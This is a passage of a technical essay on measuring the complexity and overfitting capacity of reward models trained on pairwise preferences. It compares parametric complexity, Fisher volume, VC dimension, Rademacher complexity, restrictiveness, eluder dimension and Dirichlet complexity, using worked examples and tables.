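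The proof starts from an unconstrained model, in which each comparison has its own probability. The previous section replaced the probability for a single pair with an angle between 0 and π, so that equal distances represent equal differences between distributions. With n comparisons, the n angles range over an n-dimensional cube with sides of length π. In a linear head, q weights determine all n angles, so the angles cannot vary freely. As the weights run through all their values, the angles trace out a q-dimensional surface inside the cube, and the Fisher volume is the area of that surface.

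With one weight and two comparisons, the cube is a square and the surface is a curve. If both differences are positive, both angles increase as the weight rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. The curve therefore runs from one corner of the square to the opposite one without turning back, so it cannot be longer than two sides of the square, which total 2π.

Dowty extends this argument to higher dimensions by projecting the surface onto q of the n axes. If the q differences for those axes are linearly independent, the projection fills a q-dimensional cube of side π and covers each point once. A projection is never larger than the surface, which gives the lower bound. The surface is never larger than the sum of its (n choose q) projections, which gives the upper bound.

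The lower bound of π^q is reached only in degenerate cases. Feature differences are in general position if any q of them are linearly independent. This is usually true when the features vary continuously, unless the same responses recur across comparisons. For differences in general position, Dowty uses a generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem to raise the lower bound to π^q · √(n choose q). In the square, this means that the curve is at least as long as the diagonal.

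For 4,096 weights and 60,000 comparisons, that still leaves a range of almost 7,500 nats between the smallest and the largest possible volume. Dowty argued that for randomly drawn features the volume grows with n in the same way as the lower bound, and a few computer experiments suggested that it is a constant multiple of it. Dowty therefore used the lower bound as the estimate, which gives

complexity ≈ (q/2) ln(π/2) + ½ ln(n choose q).

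This comes to about 8,400 nats in the example, while BIC's penalty of (q/2) ln n is about 22,500. The highest possible value for any model of 60,000 labels is n ln 2, or about 41,600.

Dowty tested the estimate on a simulated black and white picture of 151 by 201 pixels, after reversing about 10% of the pixels at random. The task resembles learning from preference labels when one in ten is wrong. The candidate features were 86,724 line segments, and Dowty had to choose how strongly to shrink their weights towards zero. Using the volume estimate to choose gave a mean absolute error of 0.0930, against 0.1065 for cross-validation. Cross-validation had a slightly lower root-mean-square error, at 0.2527 against 0.2574. One picture isn't enough to tell which method is more accurate, but the volume estimate was much faster.

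### Three responses, compared once per pair

The exact complexity is easy to work out for three responses A, B and C to one prompt, if one person compares A with B, B with C, and C with A. These three comparisons involve two independent reward differences, and their labels can come out in eight ways.

Six of the eight correspond to a ranking, such as A over B, B over C and A over C. The head can fit each of these perfectly by spreading the rewards further and further apart, so the best likelihood approaches 1. The other two are cycles, for which equal rewards are the best fit, as with the majority cycle in the first section. Their likelihood is ½ · ½ · ½ = 1/8. The sum over all labellings is

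C = 6 · 1 + 2 · 1/8 = 6.25,

and the complexity is ln 6.25 = 1.83 nats. A model without constraints, which can fit the cycles too, has a complexity of ln 8 = 2.08. Having to assign a single score to each response therefore costs this model only a quarter of a nat of flexibility.

Dowty's estimate for the same case is 1.00 nats, little more than half the true value. Using the smallest volume explains only part of the shortfall, because Rissanen's approximation gives only 1.55 nats even with the largest volume the theorem allows.

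With four responses and all six pairs, there are 64 possible labellings. The head can perfectly fit the 24 that are consistent with a ranking. In another 16, one response wins or loses all its comparisons and the other three form a cycle, so the best likelihood is 1/8 each. In the last 24, a cycle runs through all four responses, and the best likelihood is 0.026 each. These likelihoods sum to C = 24 + 2 + 0.63 = 26.6, so the complexity is ln C = 3.28 nats, out of a possible 4.16. If the six comparisons involved twelve unrelated responses and there were enough features, the head could fit all 64 labellings, and the complexity would be 4.16 nats.

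Developers lose this protection if they ask for a ranking and split it into pairs, because only the 24 transitive labellings can then occur, and the head fits every one of them perfectly. Cover found that a linear score can produce every ranking of a set of points once the number of features is at least one less than the number of points. With 4,096 features, a linear head can typically reproduce any ranking of the handful of responses to a single prompt.

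### How many labellings a linear head can fit perfectly

The same count is possible for larger data sets. Each comparison divides the possible weights in two by the sign of w·z. In the example with three responses, the weights form a plane, and the three comparisons cut it along three lines through the origin into six sectors, one for each ranking. Drmota, Jacquet and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition of Regret for Logistic Regression with Large Weights*, draw the same picture for three arbitrary feature vectors. All weights in a sector order every pair the same way, and moving outwards from the origin brings all the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Each sector therefore corresponds to one separable labelling, meaning one that the head can fit perfectly.

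For n differences in general position, the number of separable labellings is

2 · [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose q−1)].

With n = 3 and q = 2 this gives the six rankings. Cover and Efron trace the geometrical theorem behind the count to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) applied the theorem to pattern recognition and concluded that a family with q degrees of freedom has a natural capacity of 2q patterns.

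If n is at most q, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so the head can fit every possible labelling. The complexity then saturates at its maximum for n labels, which is n bits, or n ln 2 nats. If n is 2q, the formula gives 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the head can fit exactly half of the labellings. These alone contribute 2ⁿ⁻¹ to the sum C, so the complexity is within one bit of its maximum.

When q is large, the share of separable labellings falls abruptly as the number of comparisons passes 2q. By the large-sample formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, a head with 4,096 weights can fit about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 comparisons, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400. So a developer who trains this head on 8,000 comparisons should expect it to reach 100% training accuracy even if every label is assigned at random.

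Reward models that include annotator characteristics reach saturation sooner. Lee and colleagues multiply each response feature by each annotator characteristic and give every product its own weight. With 4,096 features and ten characteristics, there are 40,960 weights. Since 60,000 comparisons is well below twice that number, the head can fit practically any labelling of them if the differences are in general position. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of weights by restricting the weight matrix to a low rank. The reward is then no longer linear in the parameters, so neither Dowty's theorem nor Cover's count applies.

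### The exact complexity of a large head

Beyond saturation, the labellings that the head fits imperfectly also contribute to C. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, show that they contribute little. Cover's count is a lower bound on C for differences in general position, and Chardon and colleagues prove that for any differences

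C ≤ (n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose q).

The proof gives each comparison a random threshold. A wins if w·z is above the threshold, and B wins otherwise. If the thresholds come from the logistic distribution, A wins with probability σ(w·z), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Any fixed set of thresholds divides the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in one region produce the same labelling. The highest likelihood that any weights give a labelling cannot exceed the probability that some region produces it. C is therefore at most the average number of regions, and a standard result in geometry limits that number to the sum above.

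For 4,096 weights and 60,000 comparisons, the exact complexity is between the two bounds of 14,941 and 14,943 nats. The table lists values in nats from the same formulas for other numbers of comparisons, again assuming the differences are in general position.

| Comparisons (n) | Maximum, n ln 2 | Exact complexity | Dowty's estimate | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,839 | 2,839 | 925 | 17,035 |
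| 8,192 | 5,678 | 5,678 | 3,762 | 18,454 |
| 20,000 | 13,863 | 10,135 | 5,992 | 20,282 |
| 60,000 | 41,589 | 14,942 | 8,396 | 22,532 |

Dowty's estimate is too low in every row, by two thirds in the first and 44% in the last. The BIC penalty is too high in every row, and in the first three it exceeds the maximum complexity any model could have.

The exact value also makes the approximation unnecessary for this kind of model. A developer can calculate the bounds from n and q alone in a fraction of a second. In general position, therefore, the complexity adds almost no information about a linear head beyond the number of weights and the number of comparisons. It would be the same to within about two nats whether the features came from a good language model or a random number generator.

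### Where Rissanen's approximation fails

When q equals n, the surface fills the whole cube, so its Fisher volume is exactly πⁿ. Rissanen's approximation then gives (n/2) ln(π/2), or 0.23 nats per comparison, while the true value is 0.69. These figures match those for a single pair compared once, in the first row of the previous section's table, because a saturated head amounts to n such models side by side. The total error is therefore n times the error for one.

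The approximation can also rank two heads in the wrong order. For a fixed number of comparisons, Dowty's estimate rises with the number of weights until q reaches 0.61n, then falls. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is 4,700 nats for a head with 6,110 weights and 2,260 nats for one with 10,000. The larger head can fit everything the smaller one can, so its true complexity cannot be lower. Both true complexities are practically at the maximum of about 6,930 nats. Using the true volume would not correct the order, because Dowty's figure is a lower bound for the smaller head and exact for the larger one.

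More data does not fix this for a linear head with unlimited weights, although it did for the models of forgetting. The number of separable labellings grows like n^(q−1) when q is fixed, and each adds 1 to C. For randomly drawn features, Rissanen's approximation implies that C grows only like n^(q/2). With three or more weights, the approximation therefore falls further below C as the number of comparisons grows. A finite volume is not enough to make the formula valid for large n, although Dowty took it to be.

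Very large weights cause the trouble, because the approximation assumes that plenty of comparisons help determine the best-fitting weights. However many comparisons there are, some weights are so large that the head is almost certain about all but a few. Drmota and colleagues studied how the complexity depends on the size of the weights by limiting the length of w to R, with feature vectors of length 1. With a fixed R, the complexity grows like (q/2) ln n, as in Rissanen's formula. It grows faster when R grows with n, and once R is somewhat larger than n, its growth is between (q−1) ln n and (q+1) ln n.

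### Worst-case and typical overfitting

Even an accurate value of the complexity would not predict the generalisation gap. Suppose that people's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with some true weights. After training, the head assigns the training labels a higher likelihood than the true weights do, because it has also fitted some of the noise. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, Λ, measures how much noise the head has fitted. Chardon and colleagues point out that C is exactly the average of exp(Λ), whatever the true weights are.

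An average of exponentials depends heavily on rare, extreme cases, which here are labellings that the head fits perfectly although the true weights make them very unlikely. Typical values of Λ are much smaller. Chardon and colleagues prove that if the features follow a standard normal distribution and there are enough comparisons, Λ is, with high probability, at most of order q. In classical theory, its average is near q/2. In the running example, that would be about 2,000 nats, while ln C is almost 15,000.

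The difference can lead MDL to reject a head that works. Suppose that for each of the 60,000 pairs, 70% of people prefer one of the two responses, and the head can represent these preferences exactly. The true weights then have a total loss of about 36,700 nats, and fitting the noise in the labels lowers it to about 34,600. Adding the exact complexity gives a description length of 49,500. A model that treats every label as a coin toss has a description length of only 41,600, so MDL selects it, even if Dowty's lower estimate of the complexity reduces the head's total to 43,000. But the large-sample theory behind AIC predicts that the trained head will have a loss of about 0.65 per comparison on unseen labels, compared with 0.69 for the coin toss. AIC, with its penalty of q, would select the head.

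These figures are rough. Chardon and colleagues show that, for random labels and normally distributed features, the classical distribution of Λ is accurate only if q^(3/2) is much smaller than n, and here q^(3/2) is more than four times n. But the exact complexity would have to be about half the estimate to reverse the MDL conclusion, and the error in the typical value of Λ is unlikely to account for a difference that large.

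For some sets of comparisons, however, the typical amount of fitted noise does approach the worst case. Chardon and colleagues construct an example in which the features are powers of a single number t, such as 1, t and t², so the reward difference is a polynomial in t. All but about q/2 of the n comparisons have the same label, and the exceptions are scattered among the rest. A polynomial with q coefficients can be negative at each exception and positive at all the others, so the head fits every label. Λ is then of the order of q ln(n/q), as is the complexity. It is unclear whether real preference data ever look like this, but fitting a few stray labels in an otherwise unanimous data set is a plausible kind of overfitting.

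### Which pairs people compare

The same head can be much more flexible on one data set than on another of the same size. Suppose a head has one weight and is trained on two comparisons. If the two differences are equal, C is 2.5, the same as for one pair compared twice. If one difference is far larger than the other, C approaches 3, because the head can predict the comparison with the larger difference almost with certainty while giving the other a probability near one half. If the smaller difference is exactly zero, C jumps down to 2, and the Fisher volume jumps from almost 2π to π.

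Dowty shows that such jumps are possible whenever q is smaller than n. A model whose features are exactly zero in many comparisons can therefore be much less complex than one whose features are only close to zero. This could matter for a reward model built on a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a response contains a list. When two responses agree on every feature, their difference is zero and comparing them adds nothing to the complexity. A language model's features, however, are hardly ever exactly equal for two different responses.

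Repeating comparisons has a larger effect. Suppose a developer picks 4,096 pairs with linearly independent differences and has 15 people judge each, giving 61,440 comparisons. Chardon and colleagues show that the sum C then splits into a product with one factor for each pair. Each factor is the value of C for a single pair compared 15 times, which is 5.55, so the complexity is 4,096 · ln 5.55, or about 7,000 nats. For 61,440 comparisons in general position, it would be about 15,000 nats. Repeated labels for a pair lower the complexity because the head has to give them all the same probability, so it can't fit each one separately.

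Rissanen's approximation is also more accurate here, because each of the 4,096 reward differences is now estimated from 15 labels. It gives about 6,500 nats, an error of 8%. The approximation is least accurate when there are many different pairs with one label each, as is usual in preference data.

Parametric complexity concerns only the labels of the pairs in the data set, not how well the head will predict preferences between other responses. A wider variety of pairs may be more useful for predicting those preferences, so the lower complexity does not show that repeated labels are the better purchase.

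### Rescaling the features

If a developer multiplies one feature by 1,000, dividing the corresponding weight by 1,000 keeps the head's predictions the same. Dowty proves that the Fisher volume stays the same under any invertible linear change of the features, such as a rotation. The exact complexity also stays the same, because the set of available distributions does not change.

But developers usually restrict how freely a head can fit the labels. When the labels are separable, larger weights always lower the loss, so training has to stop early or penalize large weights. Both make the outcome depend on the features' scale. If the penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, a feature that is 1,000 times larger needs a weight 1,000 times smaller to have the same effect on the reward, so the penalty for that effect is a million times smaller.

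Early stopping favours large features in the same way. In the first step of gradient descent from zero, the enlarged feature's weight moves 1,000 times as far, and because the feature is also 1,000 times as large, its contribution to the reward is a million times as large. A head trained with early stopping therefore relies mostly on its large features, and can fit much less noise than we would expect from its complexity.

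Suppose the 4,096 features vary substantially in only 100 directions, and a million times less in the others. With 60,000 comparisons in general position, the exact complexity is still 14,942 nats. If the variation in the other directions were exactly zero, q would be 100 and the complexity only about 735 nats. Rounding errors in computing the features could determine which value results, even though a head trained with a moderate penalty would make nearly the same predictions in both cases.

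Limiting the length of w to R makes the measure sensitive to the scale of the features. For feature vectors of length at most 1, Drmota and colleagues cite a bound on the complexity that grows like (q/2) ln(nR²/q). Doubling every feature has the same effect as doubling R and raises this bound by q ln 2, or about 2,800 nats for 4,096 weights. Li and colleagues also limit the lengths of the features and the weights. In their analysis, a constant that describes how hard the preferences are to learn can grow exponentially with the product of the two limits.

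The developer then has to choose R. Developers usually choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which requires labels. A complexity that depends on R can therefore be computed without labels only if the developer can choose R without them.

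## Other ways to measure flexibility without fitting the data

Parametric complexity depends on how probable a family of models can make each possible set of labels. Learning theorists and economists have proposed other measures of flexibility, which differ in what counts as a good fit and in which data sets they consider. We can compare most of them on the small reward model example from the previous section, where people compare each pair of the responses A, B and C once. The model can perfectly fit six of the eight possible labellings, all except the two cycles.

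### VC dimension

A reward model labels a comparison by giving one response the higher reward. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of models is the size of the largest set of comparisons that the family can label in every possible way. In the example, the VC dimension is 2, because the rewards can order A against B and B against C in all four ways but cannot produce a cycle among all three responses. For a linear head with q weights, the VC dimension is q.

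A family with VC dimension d can produce at most (n choose 0) + … + (n choose d) labellings of n comparisons. For a linear head, this is the same upper bound that Chardon and colleagues proved for C. In the example, the bound is seven labellings, one more than the true number.

Learning theorists use this count to limit the generalisation gap. In a standard version, if the comparisons are independent, then with 95% probability the accuracies on training and new comparisons differ by at most

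√( 8 · [d ln(2en/d) + ln 80] / n ).

For a head with 4,096 weights trained on 60,000 comparisons, the limit is 1.55, which is useless because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 35 million comparisons. The limit is so loose because it has to hold for every possible source of data and every member of the family, including the one that overfits most.

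### Success at fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity depends on which comparisons are in the data set. Suppose we replace their labels with coin flips and find the member of the family that gets the most labels right. The Rademacher complexity is the share of labels that member gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over all possible outcomes of the flips. It is 1 if the family can fit every possible set of labels, and close to 0 if no member does much better than chance. In the example, the model gets all three labels right for the six rankings and two out of three for the cycles. That averages 92% right and 8% wrong, so the complexity is 0.83.

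If the labels were coin flips, the model that fits them best would get 92% right in training and 50% right on new labels, a gap of 42 percentage points. For pure noise, the gap is always half the Rademacher complexity. For real labels, theory guarantees only that the gap is at most the full Rademacher complexity, plus a small allowance for chance.

Labelling the same pair repeatedly lowers the measure, as it lowers parametric complexity. The measure is 1 for ten unrelated pairs with one label each and 0.25 for one pair with ten labels. For 60,000 comparisons in general position, the number of separable labellings implies that a head with 4,096 weights can get at most about 85% of random labels right. On 4,096 linearly independent pairs with 15 labels each, the same head can get about 60% right.

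A version based on reward differences instead of right and wrong answers can account for the size of the weights. If the weight vector has norm at most B and the feature differences have norm at most 1, the complexity is at most B/√n, however many weights there are. With B = 10 and 60,000 comparisons, the expected gap in the Bradley–Terry loss is then at most 0.08. This limit is much more useful than the one from the VC dimension, but the developer has to choose B, which usually requires labels.

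Finding the best fit to random labels is difficult even for a linear head, so in practice researchers approximate it by training the model on those labels. For a large reward model, this takes as much compute as ordinary training. Deep networks can often fit random labels perfectly, and those that do all have the maximum complexity of 1.

### The share of outcomes a model allows

Economists face a similar problem when a theory of behaviour fits an experiment well, because the theory might have fitted almost any result. In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten analyses a measure for theories that allow some outcomes and exclude others. The theory's area a is the share of possible outcomes it allows, its hit rate r is the share of observed outcomes it allows, and its predictive success is r − a.

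The small reward model allows six of the eight labellings, so its area is 0.75. If 90% of people give labels that form a ranking, its predictive success is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. If people labelled at random, their labels would form a ranking 75% of the time, so the model's predictive success would be zero on average.

The area is much less informative for large data sets with noisy labels. A head with 4,096 weights can fit fewer than one in 10^11,000 of the possible labellings of 60,000 comparisons in general position. But noisy labels would almost never be among them, so the hit rate would also be practically zero.

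Treating the model's probabilities as its predictions does not help, because the possible predictions of a linear head then form the surface inside a cube from the previous section, and a surface has no volume. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that parametric theories in general get the same area of zero, regardless of how much behaviour they can approximate.

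### Misfit to synthetic data

Restrictiveness avoids this problem by measuring how close a model can get to the data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, draw synthetic patterns of behaviour at random from a set that the analyst considers possible, and define

restrictiveness = (average misfit of the best-fitting member of the family) / (average misfit of a simple baseline).

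The result is 0 for a family that can reproduce every pattern and 1 for one that does no better than the baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues show how this differs from Selten's area using two models that predict a pair of outcomes, each between 0 and 1. The first model allows every pair in which the second outcome is higher. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Both have an area of 0.5, but restrictiveness is about 0.30 for the first model and 0.02 for the grid, because every point in the square is close to one of the grid's allowed cells.

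For the small reward model, suppose we draw the log-odds of the three preferences independently and uniformly between −2 and 2, measure misfit by squared distance, and use equal rewards as the baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. This excludes one of three directions, so a third of the squared distance remains on average and the restrictiveness is 1/3. The same argument gives 1 − q/n for a linear head with q independent directions and n different pairs, or 0.93 for 4,096 weights and 60,000 pairs. As with the VC dimension and parametric complexity in general position, the result depends only on the numbers of weights and comparisons.

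Restrictiveness does not measure how much noise a family can fit. If the data consist of 4,096 linearly independent pairs with 15 labels each, the head can produce any pattern of average preferences, so its restrictiveness falls to zero. But it can fit much less noise than it could with 60,000 different pairs. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) state in an earlier draft of the paper that the measure is not designed to guard against overfitting.

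They want to find out whether a theory fits because it is right or because it is flexible. In the draft, they test cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both probabilities and amounts of money when they value a gamble. A version with three parameters captured 95% of the predictable variation in how people valued 25 gambles, but its restrictiveness was only 0.29. Without the parameter for distorting amounts of money, the model captured 91% and its restrictiveness rose to 0.49. They also note that the VC dimension is known for very few economic models, whereas simulation can estimate restrictiveness for any model that can be fitted.

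Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend the restrictiveness measure from families of models to whole training procedures, including ones that use language models. They run the procedure on noise-free synthetic data and measure how poorly its output fits. A developer could test a fine-tuning pipeline this way, but each synthetic data set would require a training run. Fudenberg, Gao and You also report that Ellis and Neff (2026) connected a finite-sample version of restrictiveness to Rademacher complexity and derived a bound on generalisation error from it.

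A model's flexibility may depend less on its formula than on which parameter values are plausible. Einsiedler compared three theories of how people value gambles and found that their formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour. Restricting the parameters to values typical of earlier research ruled out most of the rest. This resembles a linear head that can fit many labellings but whose training favours small weights.

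### How area and restrictiveness relate to parametric complexity

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows that versions of both economic measures follow from parametric complexity. For Selten's area, Cueva gives each allowed outcome a best likelihood of 1 and each excluded outcome a best likelihood of 1/N, where N is the number of possible outcomes. The complexity is then

ln(allowed outcomes + excluded outcomes / N),

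which ranks theories in the same order as their area.

For three responses, Cueva's formula gives ln(6 + 2/8) = ln 6.25, which equals the parametric complexity of the Bradley–Terry model. They match because the model fits a cycle best by giving each comparison a probability of 1/2, for a likelihood of 1/8. For four responses, the formula gives ln 24.6, which is below the true value of ln 26.6 because the Bradley–Terry model can fit some of the excluded labellings better than it would with probabilities of 1/2.

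Cueva modifies restrictiveness by replacing the average misfit with the average best likelihood. In the example, this average is 0.78 for the reward model and 0.125 for coin flips, so the ratio is again 6.25. The logarithm of this ratio always equals the difference between the two models' parametric complexities. Cueva's version can rank models differently from the original measure, because likelihood does not fall in proportion to distance. But likelihoods let MDL combine fit and flexibility in a single criterion, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues leave that trade-off to the analyst.

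The penalty for flexibility is also stricter than Selten's. Cueva reanalysed an experiment in which 96 people chose among eight strategies for a prisoner's dilemma. A theory of moral motivation allowed three of the strategies, which 55% of people chose, so its predictive success was 0.18, but its code was 7% longer than one that treats all eight strategies as equally likely. When Cueva added random errors to the theory, with worse errors less likely, its code became 11% shorter than the uniform one.

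### Two theories with two parameters each

Cueva's main example compares two theories of how people value gambles. In expected utility theory, people weight each outcome by its probability but value additional money less the more they have. An amount x has utility (ω + x)^α, with parameters ω and α. In dual theory, people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities, giving a probability p the weight exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ), with parameters δ and γ.

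Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory, with noisy valuations of 50 gambles in each data set, and recorded how often each criterion selected the theory that had produced the data. The complexities come from Rissanen's approximation.

| Theory that produced the data | Complexity (nats) | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.88 | 48% | 68% | 99% |
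| Dual theory | 5.12 | >99% | >99% | 99% |

The difference of 3.24 nats means dual theory can produce about 26 times as many distinguishable distributions as expected utility. Cueva explains that α and ω jointly control how strongly the utility curve bends, so a change in one can partly offset a change in the other. By contrast, δ and γ separately control the height and curvature of the probability weights. Dual theory can therefore often fit noisy data generated by expected utility better than expected utility itself can.

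Cueva attributes cross-validation's errors to unstable estimates of α and ω, which can make expected utility predict held-out valuations worse than dual theory even when expected utility is true. So someone who wants to know which theory is true should prefer MDL, but a developer who wants accurate predictions might reasonably prefer the theory that cross-validation chooses.

MDL can also select the wrong theory when the data are noisy, because it then tends to select the simpler one. When Cueva raised the noise from 0.10 to 0.18 of the difference between a gamble's two prizes, MDL recovered dual theory in 89% of cases.

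### The effect of the questions asked

The choice of gambles can change which theory is more complex. Cueva simplified each theory to one parameter, α or γ, and compared three sets of 50 gambles. One set covered wide ranges of prizes and probabilities. Another limited prizes to between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third limited probabilities to between 0.32 and 0.42. The last three columns show how often each criterion recovered the less complex theory when that theory was true.

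| Gambles | Expected utility (nats) | Dual theory (nats) | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 2.50 | 2.18 | 98% | 97% | >99% |
| Narrow prizes | 0.19 | 2.18 | 88% | 56% | 99% |
| Narrow probabilities | 1.97 | 0.04 | 88% | 49% | >99% |

Over a narrow range of prizes, any utility curve is almost straight, so α has little effect on the predictions. The weighting function leaves a probability of about 0.37 unchanged for any γ, so γ has little effect when all the probabilities are close to that. The value of 0.04 barely passes Navarro's check that the estimate be positive, so the approximation may be inaccurate there, but the direction of the change is clear.

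This effect depends on Cueva restricting the parameters to values between 0 and 1. A linear head with unlimited weights would not show it, because rescaling the features leaves its complexity unchanged, but a similar effect should occur when training penalises large weights. For example, if the two responses in each pair are nearly equal in length, a penalised weight on length can fit little noise. Cueva suggests calculating complexity before an experiment to find such imbalances, and a developer could do the same before buying labels.

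### Covering numbers and eluder dimension

Theoretical work on RLHF usually measures flexibility with covering numbers and the eluder dimension. A covering number is the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the family is within a tolerance ε of at least one of them. For a single pair whose reward difference lies between −10 and 10, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 100 values. The spacing in geometric complexity depends on the amount of data, and with a thousand comparisons of the same pair, it distinguishes only about 40 values.

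The eluder dimension measures how often a new comparison can reveal a disagreement between reward models that agreed on the earlier ones. For two models in the family, let Δᵢ be the difference between the reward differences they give for comparison i. The uncertainty about comparison t is the largest value, over all pairs of models, of

Δₜ² / (λ + Δ₁² + … + Δₜ₋₁²),

where λ is a positive constant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, cap each value at 1, add them up over T comparisons, and define the eluder dimension as the largest total that any sequence of comparisons can produce.

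If the family covers a single pair, with rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the total is 3.5 after ten comparisons and 5.8 after a hundred. For a linear head, the total grows roughly like q ln T, because reward functions that agree on q well-chosen comparisons can disagree only a little on others.

A family with few members can still have a high eluder dimension. Suppose there are a million responses, and each candidate reward model gives a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to the rest. The natural logarithm of the number of candidates is only 13.8. But each comparison of two new responses can separate two candidates that agreed on all earlier comparisons. The responses can be split into 500,000 such pairs, so the eluder dimension is at least 500,000.

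Wu and colleagues use these quantities to limit how far a policy trained with RLHF can fall short of the best one. When training alternates between collecting labels and updating the policy, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of the order of

exp(η) · (eluder dimension) · ln(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The constant η controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. For infinite families, a covering number takes the place of N.

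With a fixed data set, the eluder dimension drops out and the coverage of the data matters instead. The policy is within ε of the best one if the number of comparisons is at least

6η · exp(2η + 1) · K · ln(N/δ) / ε.

Here K is the largest ratio between how often the reference model would produce a pair of responses and how often that pair occurs in the data. Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), the required number of comparisons can be very large. Suppose a head has 4,096 weights that can each take ten values, and rewards stay between 0 and 1. Then ln N is about 9,400, and with η = 1 a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires about 11 million comparisons. Raising η to 5 multiplies this by about 15,000, because a larger η lets the policy move further from the reference model and exploit errors in the reward model more.

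With everything else fixed, doubling the number of comparisons halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. The result assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, so it does not cover cyclic preferences or any other pattern the family cannot represent. The limit applies to the policy's performance, not the reward model's generalisation gap. A family with a lower limit may still overfit more in practice, since these limits can be far above the actual shortfall. Wu and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they compare ways of choosing responses in small simulations with six possible responses.

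### Another measure called geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, gave the name "geometric complexity" to a quantity that does not count distributions. It is a version of the Dirichlet energy from mathematical analysis, so Dirichlet complexity is a less confusing name. For a trained function f and a set D of inputs, it is

(1/|D|) · Σ ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖², summed over the inputs x in D.

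The gradient ∇ₓ f(x) measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, whereas the Fisher information concerns changes to the parameters. For a linear head with the features as inputs, the Dirichlet complexity is the squared length of w, so it differs between models in the same family. If a developer doubles every feature and halves every weight, the preferences and the Fisher volume stay the same, but the Dirichlet complexity falls to a quarter of its original value.

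Dherin and colleagues found that several common ways of reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, also reduce Dirichlet complexity. Dirichlet complexity fell too when they trained an image classifier with a larger share of wrong labels, so a low value does not mean the labels were clean.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, proved an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data. The bound includes the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, and a term that grows with the square root of the Dirichlet complexity. In their experiments, the Dirichlet complexity rose and fell with the generalisation gap as an image classifier trained on real or random labels. They did not establish whether the bound is tight enough to be useful for large networks.

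The proof also requires the Poincaré inequality, under which a function that hardly changes near any input cannot vary much overall. Munn and colleagues note that this condition fails when the inputs are isolated points, because a function can be flat around each point and still differ between points. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the proof does not cover a reward model that takes text as input.

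Dirichlet complexity can be computed before training, but its initial value mostly reflects how the developer set the initial weights. Dherin and colleagues found that networks with standard random weights start close to the zero function, and that deeper networks start closer. If a developer adds a reward head with all its weights at zero, the initial Dirichlet complexity is zero for any language model. The initial value therefore can't predict how much noise the reward model will fit.

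### What each measure requires

Some measures do not need the trained reward model but require many fits to artificial data, which can take more compute than training the reward model. The last column of the table gives the values for three responses, with each pair compared once.

| Measure | Compared items | Preference labels | Trained weights | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric complexity | Yes | No | No | 1.83 nats |
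| VC dimension | No | No | No | 2 |
| Rademacher complexity | Yes | No | No, but fits to random labels | 0.83 |
| Selten's area | Yes | No | No | 0.75 |
| Restrictiveness | Yes | No | No, but fits to synthetic data | 0.33 |
| Covering number | Only their range | No | No | Depends on the tolerance |
| Eluder dimension | No, assumes the worst sequence | No | No | Grows with the number of comparisons |
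| Dirichlet complexity | Yes | Only to train the model | Yes | Depends on the trained weights |

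## Why the Fisher volume breaks down for neural reward models

Rissanen's approximation gives a complexity that is too low for a linear head. For a neural network, it usually gives no usable number because the Fisher volume is zero or infinite. The exact parametric complexity still exists, but it is the same for every network that can fit any set of labels. Most proposed repairs either add constants that the developer has to choose or require the trained weights.

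### Redundant parameters

Suppose a reward model multiplies one feature x by two weights, a and b, so the reward is r = abx. If the feature differs by z between two responses, the reward difference is abz. The Fisher information of a linear head is the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over the comparisons. In a network, the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the parameters replaces z. Here the gradient is (bz, az), so the Fisher information for one comparison is p(1 − p)z² times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²).

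The determinant of this matrix is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for any a and b. It stays zero with more comparisons, because the gradient always points along (b, a). Doubling a and halving b leaves every reward unchanged, so one direction in the parameter space is always flat. The logarithm of the Fisher volume is therefore minus infinity, as in the earlier example of a single pair with two rewards. A developer who used Rissanen's approximation would select this model over r = wx whatever the labels, although both contain the same distributions.

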